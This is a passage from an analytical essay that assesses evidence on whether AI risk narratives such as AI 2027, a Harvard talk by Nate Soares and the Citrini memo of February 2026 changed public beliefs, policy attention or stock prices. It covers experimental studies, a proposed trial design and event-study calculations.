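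The results on specific policies were less clear, because all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Thinking about AI for a few minutes may have been enough to raise support.

Battiston and colleagues also measured what people did. About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% signed one on Change.org, so stated intentions overstated actual signing about fourteenfold. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced stated willingness to sign by roughly 3 percentage points.

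Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that stories like *AI 2027* draw attention away from the harms AI is already causing. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, they showed news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Respondents worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms, according to the summary in the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

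According to the review, this leaves open what happens inside institutions. A committee has a limited number of hearing days, so its members could replace a hearing on biased algorithms with one on superintelligence even if no voter had become less worried about bias. An experiment on individual concern therefore can't settle whether a scenario diverts policy attention.

Headlines and short statements are also much shorter than a 15,000-word story. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They paid Americans $16.50 each to read a packet of three articles and answer questions before and after. Most packets explained AI neutrally, in language that either did or didn't make it sound human, and this choice made little difference to people's views. A separate "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks had a substantial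 effect on its 97 readers. One question, on whether AI will match human doctors within 10 to 20 years, comes close to measuring a timeline belief.

Hou and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test. This removed 3 of 100 people from the Doomsday group and 82 of 800 from the other groups. Because the test came after the reading, the remaining groups are no longer purely random. The Doomsday group may include a few less careful readers who would have failed the test after a duller packet, though this is unlikely to explain a substantial effect.

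### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the probabilities attendees gave before and after the event that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

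The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because attendees chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

The audience was far from typical. People chose to attend an evening lecture about extinction, which the organisers had advertised mainly to Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and a bookshop's mailing list. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, although the researchers were not told to assume unimpeded development. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

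About 180 people attended, and half of them answered both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise, their answers would have had to fall by an average of about 14 points. That seems unlikely, though people who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave before the second survey.

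The largest increases came from people who said they had known little about the subject:

| Stated prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares recorded attendees' risk estimates before the talk, but asked about prior familiarity only afterwards. People the talk had persuaded might have decided they had known little before, while those it hadn't persuaded might have said they already knew the material. That would produce the pattern in the table even if familiarity made no difference. The fall among experts is especially uncertain because it comes from two people.

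The study had no control group, but the two surveys were only about an hour apart, so a new model or a news story is a much less likely explanation than it would be in a monthly series. Two other explanations are more likely than outside news. Soares gave the talk and helped write the study, and people who have just heard an hour of argument may give the answer they think the speaker wants. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but can't eliminate it. Some people may also change their answer simply because they see the question twice. Asking a comparable audience the same questions before and after a lecture on an unrelated topic, such as black holes, would show how much of the change to expect without Soares.

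Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, comparing the observed split (29 up, 6 down) with a model in which people are equally likely to move either way. This is strong evidence that the movement was not random, but it doesn't distinguish persuasion from politeness, because both would push answers upward.

Asking people whether their views have changed is even less reliable. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for safe AI, people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. After an hour-long event at Harvard, only a third of the matched audience gave a higher probability than before. The audiences and questions differed, but people can more easily say that a text affected them than change their estimate.

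### Whether a story adds anything to a plain statement

A scenario might persuade people because of its evidence or simply because it is a story. Social psychologists have found that imagining a future event makes it seem more probable. *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy*, a review of research on memory and helping, cites work by Carroll for this finding. In Carroll's 1978 paper, people who imagined Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election became more likely to expect that candidate to win.

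Adding detail can have the same effect, even though it should lower the probability. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Another judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations, and gave a higher probability. That can't be right, because

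P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and multiplying by a probability never makes a number larger. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and, if it does, a 30% chance that staff find signs that it has goals of its own. The chance of both is 3%. A reader who finds the pair more believable than AGI alone has made the forecasters' mistake.

People who changed their predicted date for AGI after reading *AI 2027* did not necessarily make an error. Some may never have considered how AGI could arrive soon, and a detailed scenario could fill that gap. An experiment can show that a story changed people's answers, but we need later events to judge whether the new answers were more accurate.

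*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an unusually strong kind of story, in which a system uses details of a person's life to write the start of a scenario and then helps the person continue it. In an experiment on science funding, people wrote for about six minutes about waiting 14 months to see a specialist after cuts to medical training grants. In another experiment, people wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. One comparison group read a ready-made story, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

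The table gives the effects in standard deviations. "Closeness" is how near the problem feels to a person's own life. The rows for the ready-made story come from subtracting one published comparison from the other.

| Outcome | Comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Personalised story vs ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Personalised story vs unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
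| Closeness | Ready-made story vs unrelated writing | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Policy support | Personalised story vs ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support | Personalised story vs unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Policy support | Ready-made story vs unrelated writing | −0.06 | 0.13 |

Both kinds of story made the problem feel closer. The personalised story also made support for satellite security much higher, but its effect on support for science funding was small and, compared with unrelated writing, could have been due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a larger effect on satellite security because the subject is less polarising. They also used more questions to measure policy support in the satellite security experiment, which may account for some of the difference.

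*AI 2027* is a ready-made story, so the subtracted rows are the most relevant to it. They suggest that such a story can make a distant problem feel much closer while hardly changing support for policy. The margin of error on comparisons of this size is about 0.15, so neither of the two policy figures for the ready-made stories is clearly different from zero. AI may also differ from both subjects, since most people had probably formed some view of it before any experiment.

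These experiments still don't isolate the effect of narrative. That would require comparing a story with a plain list of the same claims, without characters or events, and no participants read such a list. The ready-made story about science funding, in which a new treatment cures a girl's cancer, also had a different plot from the one participants wrote.

### A trial of AI 2027

No published trial appears to have used *AI 2027* or Floyd's video on its own as the treatment. 80,000 Hours used YouTube's testing feature to compare titles and thumbnails for the video. Such tests help a channel choose the version that attracts more viewers, but they don't measure what viewers believe afterwards.

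A registered video experiment comes somewhat closer. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people one of three educational videos between 16 and 27 June 2026. One video explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the control video covers an unrelated idea in economics. The entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry, last updated on 18 June, contains no results. Any results would measure the effect of a lesson in labour economics rather than a story about AGI with specific dates.

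*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a LessWrong post, did use an AI scenario as the treatment. Forty-two people from a LessWrong Telegram channel estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined that they were the US president and had just heard of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 0.86 SD, which is larger than almost any in the table above.

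The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, or arm, of a trial is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d. For d = 0.1, a study needs about 1,570 people per arm. The effects in the experiments on AI and jobs suggest that a study designed for a d much larger than 0.1 could miss a real effect.

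A useful trial would have four arms:

| Arm | What people read or watch |
|---|---|
| Text | *AI 2027* up to the point where the story splits |
| Video | Floyd's video |
| Plain statement | The scenario's main dates and claims as a list, with no plot |
| Placebo | A dated scenario of similar length about something else, such as a pandemic |

Comparing the scenario text with the placebo would measure the scenario's total effect, and comparing it with the plain statement would measure what the story adds. The story's contribution may well be smaller than the total effect. If it were 0.05 SD, the trial would need about 6,300 people in each of the scenario and plain-statement arms to detect it.

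With 1,570 people per arm, the trial would include 6,280 people. Paying each participant what Hou and colleagues paid would cost about $104,000, not counting any follow-up. 80,000 Hours estimates that it spent about $160,000 on the video, including staff time, so an organisation of that size could have afforded a trial.

All participants should state their beliefs before and after reading. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first would cut the required sample to about 800 per arm. The main question should ask for the probability of AGI by each of a few fixed years, since a median date can miss real changes in belief. An extra question could ask for the probability that both AGI and a specific event from the plot will happen. If readers rated this combination as more likely than AGI alone, some of the scenario's effect would come from the conjunction fallacy that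 Tversky and Kahneman found.

Researchers should survey people again after one month and six months, without reminding them of the scenario. If 30% dropped out by the last survey, the trial would have to start with about 2,240 people per arm to keep 1,570, unless it adjusted for people's earlier answers. The delay would also let researchers test the argument that a scenario works by changing how people react to later news. If an AI system attacked a real company between the two follow-ups, they could see whether people who had read *AI 2027* reacted more strongly than the placebo group, and random assignment would make that comparison fair.

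Political action is harder to study because it is rare. If 3% of the placebo group wrote to their representative, detecting a rise to 4% would take about 5,300 people in each group.

### From paid readers to legislators

Paid participants read things they would normally ignore. Participants in Hou and colleagues' study took 38 minutes on average to complete the whole task and had to pass a test, while the average visit to the *AI 2027* website lasts under three minutes. An experimenter could instead send people a link and let them decide whether to read the scenario. If a quarter read it, and reading has an effect of 0.1 SD, the average effect of sending the link would be 0.025 SD, which would take about 25,000 people per arm to detect.

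People who choose to read the scenario may also respond differently from people paid by a researcher to read it. At Harvard, participants who reported little familiarity changed their views most, and the As-If Machine also had larger effects on people who knew less about the subject. Readers of *AI 2027*'s text seem to have been more interested in AI than most people, so a trial on the general public could overstate how much the text changed their minds. Such a trial would better indicate how the video affected its audience, which probably included more newcomers.

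Most of these experiments also collected participants' main answers within minutes of the treatment. A change of a few points could disappear by the following week, or grow if people discussed what they had read. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey can't track individuals over time, and the Harvard study didn't follow up with participants after they left the room.

Experiments on legislators are possible, but their samples are small. Hatz and colleagues included an experiment in their survey of local American officials. Splitting the 504 officials in their second survey into two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.25 SD. A researcher could also send *AI 2027* to a random half of the 435 voting members of the US House of Representatives and count all members' speeches about AGI. This would give the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.27 SD.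 But aides talk to one another, and if they shared the scenario with offices in the control group, its effect would look smaller.

Results from the public may not apply to these officials. A member of Congress has staff to check a scenario's claims, hears from lobbyists on several sides and may have a public position to defend, which could all make a text less persuasive. But a member who is persuaded can call a hearing the following week. Trials estimate average effects, while the claim that scenarios influenced policy may depend on one or two senior people. If *AI 2027* led one committee chair to hold hearings on AGI and had no effect on 199 other officials, a trial would probably find no effect.

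## Stock prices after the Citrini memo of February 2026

In February 2026, Citrini Research and Alap Shah published a memo naming the companies they expect AI to hurt. If the effect of any scenario can be measured from public data, this one's should be, because share prices record changes in investors' beliefs minute by minute, and investors, unlike people in an experiment, lose money when they are wrong.

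### What happened on 23 February

The memo came out on Sunday 22 February. Someone linked to it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, just before 4 pm New York time that day, according to the time stamp in AIToolly's *Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that 16 million people read it on X and that the well-known investor Michael Burry shared it. Citrini (2026) later mentioned receiving death threats over such hypothetical scenarios.

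On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq Composite 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%, or 822 points. A fund that tracks software companies fell 4.7%, according to *Stock Market Update* (2026), a closing report from Briefing.com. DoorDash lost more than 6% and Mastercard more than 5%. Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears* linked the falls in payment and delivery shares to the memo.

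The memo gives a reason to sell each of these stocks. In its scenario, AI agents shop for people and compare every delivery app, so DoorDash loses customers who used to order from it out of habit. The agents also avoid card fees of 2–3% by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. American Express is hurt both by the lost fees and by job losses among its cardholders, many of whom are white-collar workers.

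Market commentators disagreed about how much the memo contributed to the selling. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called the memo the primary reason. Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, named new programming features in Anthropic's Claude Code first and the memo second. *Stock Market Update* blamed tariffs and fear of AI without mentioning the memo.

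Linas made the strongest claim, that the memo moved the Dow 821 points. The Dow weights its 30 members by share price, so a $1 fall in any member's price lowers the index by roughly 6 points. IBM's $33.78 fall therefore accounts for about 210 of the 821 points, but *Stock Market Update* attributes that fall to Anthropic's news. American Express, which the memo does discuss, accounts for about 150 points.

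### The other news that week

CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026), *Stock Market Update* and Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, together report most of the rival events:

| Date | News | Shares most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Week to 20 February | Blue Owl, an investment firm, restricts withdrawals | Asset managers |
| 20 February | The Supreme Court rules most of President Trump's main tariffs illegal; he announces a 10% replacement | Importers |
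| 21 February | Trump raises the new tariff to 15% | Importers |
| 22 February | Citrini and Shah publish the memo | Software, payments, delivery |
| 23 February | The EU pauses approval of its trade deal with the US; Trump threatens more tariffs | Importers and exporters |
| 23 February | News spreads that Claude can help modernise COBOL, an old programming language still common in banking | IBM and other IT services firms |

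Krugman adds that investors were worried about a possible American attack on Iran.

The sell-off in companies that AI might displace had also started before the memo. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the memo came out, as investors sold companies that AI seemed likely to hurt. That was a bigger fall than on 23 February, so the index could drop 1% amid news about AI without the memo.

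### Abnormal returns

An event study measures how far a share's return departs from what its usual relationship with the market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

A researcher estimates a and b from earlier trading days. The share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move is a, and b is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%.

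American Express closed at $321.24 on 23 February, down $24.94 from $346.18, a return of −7.20%. The S&P 500 fell 71.76 points from 6,909.50, a return of −1.04%. Assuming that a is zero and b is 1.2, the abnormal return is

−7.20% − (1.2 × −1.04%) ≈ −6.0%

The assumed value of b makes little difference here, since any value from 0.8 to 1.6 gives an abnormal return between −6.4% and −5.5%. If the share's abnormal return typically varied by 1.5 percentage points a day, which is also an assumption, this fall was about four times the usual size.

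So something unusual happened to American Express, but the formula doesn't identify the cause. The table uses prices and explanations from *Stock Market Update* and sets *a* to 0 and *b* to 1 for every company.

| Company | Return | Abnormal return | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13.1% | −12.1% | Claude can automate COBOL modernisation |
| Datadog (software) | −11.3% | −10.2% | AI disruption |
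| KKR (private equity) | −8.9% | −7.9% | Stakes in software companies; Blue Owl |
| Capital One | −8.8% | −7.8% | AI could slow spending by high earners |
| American Express | −7.2% | −6.2% | AI could slow spending by high earners |
| MGM Resorts (casinos) | −6.9% | −5.9% | None specific to casinos |
| Williams-Sonoma (furniture) | −6.0% | −5.0% | Tariffs |

Tariffs explain Williams-Sonoma's abnormal return, even though it is close to that of American Express. The formula also doesn't measure any effect of the memo on the market as a whole, because it subtracts the market's return. If the memo caused half of the S&P 500's fall, every figure in the third column excludes that half.

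### How the date and window change the answer

The closest published event study comes from Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*. He studied how investors responded to Anthropic's claims about modernising old code, and took 24 February as his main date. His sample has eight companies that maintain or modernise old software, including IBM, and sixteen financial companies, including American Express and Capital One. Seven large software and infrastructure companies serve as the market benchmark. Abnormal returns over several days are added together:

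| Trading days included | IT services companies | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 February | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| 23–25 February | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 19–27 February | −7.6% | −4.8% |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows that the IT services companies lost about 5.5% on 23 February, and the financial companies about 2.9%. The estimated effect is almost zero if the window starts on 24 February but large if it starts on 23 February, which was also the first day US shares traded after the memo came out. The second row could therefore equally be labelled "effect of the Citrini memo". Gong's regression has no term for the memo, so it can't separate the memo's effect from the one he was studying, and he describes the exercise as exploratory.

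The widest window takes in the Supreme Court ruling as well, and nearly doubles the financial companies' loss.

Gong's benchmark also makes his figures harder to use for judging the memo, because it includes ServiceNow, which the memo names, and other software companies that fell that Monday. Prices from *Stock Market Update* and Barchart show that six of the seven fell by an average of at least 3.4%. The abnormal fall of American Express shrinks from 6.2% when measured against the S&P 500 to at most 3.8% when measured against those six. The benchmark suits Gong's question, but it subtracts much of any effect the memo had on software stocks.

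Stock prices sometimes react well after an event, as they did with DeepSeek's R1. Taboga used a window of 24 to 27 January 2025, starting four days after the release, because market commentary placed the reaction there, though he calls the exact boundaries somewhat arbitrary. Nvidia fell 17.0% in that window. Choosing the window this way is reasonable for describing what happened, but using it to test the commentary is circular, because the window was chosen to include a fall that commentators had already noticed.

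### Did the named companies fall more?

A stronger argument for the memo's influence relies on differences between companies. Barro wrote in *Good Things Are Good* that shares of companies named in the memo, including DoorDash, ServiceNow and Blackstone, fell especially sharply. Invezz's *Citrini's thought exercise on AI sparks selloff in Visa, DoorDash, others* made a similar claim. If this is true, tariffs would not easily explain the difference.

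The claim doesn't hold for ServiceNow, which fell between 3% and 4% that Monday, according to Barchart. That was more than the S&P 500 fell but less than the software fund's 4.7%. Yet ServiceNow has one of the largest parts in the memo, in which investors learn from its imagined results for the third quarter of 2026 how AI layoffs feed on themselves.

The card companies' share prices fit the memo better. In its scenario, payment networks do less badly than card issuers, and Visa recovers some of its losses while Mastercard doesn't. On 23 February, Capital One fell 8.8% and American Express 7.2%, while Mastercard fell nearly 6% and Visa nearly 5%, according to Stocktwits. But Capital One and American Express also lend to consumers, so they would probably fall more than the networks on any fear of a recession. The memo names Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Capital One, Discover and Synchrony,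 which leaves few similar American companies to compare them with.

Citrini and Shah also didn't choose names at random. They picked companies that already looked vulnerable to AI, and such companies would tend to fall on any day when investors worried about AI. The sell-off of 12 February offers a way to correct for this, because it happened before anyone could have read the memo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the named companies fell 6% on 23 February and similar unnamed ones fell 4%, while on 12 February the falls were 3.5% and 2%. The effect of being named is then

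(6 − 4) − (3.5 − 2) = 0.5 percentage points

Comparing the stock returns of companies the memo named with those of companies it didn't name would understate the memo's total effect if readers applied its argument to both groups. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, or any event study of the memo itself.

### The rebuttals

The memo describes a loop in which companies replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies whose sales fall then cut costs by buying more AI. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, responded that week with a report by Frank Flight. According to Lichtenberg, Flight mainly objected that higher productivity lowers prices and raises real incomes, so other people spend more. Profits also get spent, invested or taxed. The economy would collapse as in the memo only if wages collapsed and the owners of capital spent almost none of their gains.

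Krugman agreed, with one exception. If the workers and firms that lost out had large debts, they might cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this. The memo's scenario does rely on such debts, because in it white-collar borrowers struggle to repay their share of a $13 trillion mortgage market. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many of those borrowers would lose their salaries, and how quickly.

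On speed, Flight noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first and level off later. He also thought that replacing office workers on this scale would require far more computing power, which would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.

In the memo, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI, saving $15 million a year. Its AI bill could therefore rise by 75%, from $20 million to $35 million, before the saving disappeared. Flight's limit would stop this company only if computing became much more expensive, which is possible if many companies made the same change at once.

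Lichtenberg also reports a view between the two, that AI could hurt workers for decades without causing a financial crash. The comparison is to the "Engels' pause" of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per person grew while wages stagnated.

These rebuttals address whether the memo was right, but even a bad argument can move prices, and measuring the memo's influence means finding out whether it did. If investors had sold because of a mistake and the critics had persuaded them of it, the shares should have recovered.

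The available figures can't show whether the financial companies' shares recovered. In Gong's data, they rose by only 0.3% relative to the software benchmark on 24 and 25 February, which is no quick rebound by that measure. Lichtenberg described Citadel's reply on 26 February, but Gong's widest window combines that day and the next with two days before the memo, so it can't isolate a later recovery. If software shares also recovered, American Express could have regained some of its loss without the gain appearing in returns measured against software companies.

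Measuring returns over a longer period doesn't solve the problem. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points a day, the standard deviation over twenty trading days is about 1.5 × √20, or 6.7 points, so a lasting loss of 6% would no longer stand out. By early April, war around the Strait of Hormuz had also given investors a much bigger reason than the memo to revise share prices.

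### Information, coordination or a label

One possible explanation is that the memo gave investors new information. Krugman objects that it was opinion and contained no news, and the memo itself says at the end that the loops it describes have not begun. But an argument based on known facts can still be new to an investor. Someone who owned Mastercard, for example, might never have considered that AI agents could avoid card fees. If this explanation is right, prices should have fallen most where the argument was least familiar, and they should have stayed down unless investors found a flaw in it.

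The memo may instead have coordinated fears that investors already had. The sell-off on 12 February shows that the fear already existed. A text is well suited to coordinating such sales when everyone knows that everyone else is reading it, because a trader who thinks the memo is nonsense may still sell if others are likely to. Suppose a share is worth $100 and trades at $98, but the trader expects nervous investors to push it to $95 by the close. Selling at $98 and buying back at $95 makes $3 a share even though the memo is wrong.

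The order of events on Monday fits this reading slightly better. The memo had been online for more than 17 hours when the market opened, but Sosnick (2026) wrote that day that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before falling. TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* says the memo circulated on Wall Street throughout Monday. However, there would be a similar delay if investors needed time to read and absorb a long argument.

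The remaining possibility is that journalists blamed the memo for a fall that would have happened without it. The memo was a better story than a tariff adjustment, and Newsquawk wrote only that it had "seemingly" sparked the fears. Sosnick was reporting the memo as the supposed cause before 1 pm, so the explanation dates from before the close, but the fall was already under way by then.

*Stock Market Update* explains the day's stock moves without the memo, but its explanation for the fall in American Express, that AI could slow spending by high earners, is close to one of the memo's arguments. It therefore supports the label reading less than it first seems to. The memo's idea may have reached the writers without its title, and a count of reports that name Citrini would miss that influence.

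The memo probably contributed to the falls in payment and delivery shares. They fell much more than the market, the memo gave a specific reason for them to fall, and neither the tariffs nor the COBOL news is an obvious alternative explanation. The evidence is much weaker for software shares, which were already falling, and weakest for IBM. Minute-by-minute prices could provide better evidence. If payment shares began to fall as posts about the memo multiplied, and long before or after any tariff or Anthropic headline, it would be hard to argue that the memo was only a label for a fall with other causes.

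### What prices say about jobs, AGI and policy

Even if the memo caused all of Monday's fall, that wouldn't mean investors believed it. In the memo's scenario, the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000 and then drops 38%, to about 4,960, which is 28% below its level on the Friday before publication. An investor who became 4 percentage points more confident in that outcome would value the index about 1.1% lower, which is slightly more than it fell on Monday.

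Share prices also reflect expected profits, so they provide little direct evidence about jobs. American Express shares could fall because investors expect its cardholders to be laid off or because they expect AI agents to avoid its fees, and only the first is a belief about employment. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.06 percentage points that day, which is consistent with fear of a weaker economy, but *Stock Market Update* attributes the move to trade tensions and trouble at asset managers.

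AGI dates are harder still to recover. As a rough approximation, a future loss lowers today's share price by

p × L / (1 + r)^T

where p is the probability of the loss, L is its size as a share of today's price, r is the annual discount rate and T is the number of years away. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of losing 60% of its value, and r is 8%. If investors expect the loss in five years instead of ten, the price falls by about 6.5%. Raising the probability from 50% to about 73% while leaving the date at ten years has the same effect. A fall of 6% or 7% is therefore compatible with a large change in timeline beliefs or none.

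In the memo, chipmakers keep thriving while the rest of the economy suffers, so investors who had come to expect very capable AI sooner might have bought chipmakers' shares. *Stock Market Update* reports no material gains in semiconductor shares or in those of other companies involved in building AI infrastructure. This is weak evidence that investors had not shortened their timelines, though tariff news may have held those shares down.

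Share prices are even weaker evidence of influence on policy. An investor can sell American Express shares without wanting any new law, and no documented response to the memo from a legislator or central banker has come to light. Citadel, a trading firm, cited a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis in its reply, which found that daily use of AI at work was stable, but that citation is not a central banker's response to Citrini. Researchers could search legislative records for distinctive terms from the memo, such as the "Transition Economy Act", which a tax on AI computing would partly fund. A bill with that name or design, introduced after February 2026 by someone who had shown no earlier interest in the idea, would be better evidence of influence on policy than share prices.
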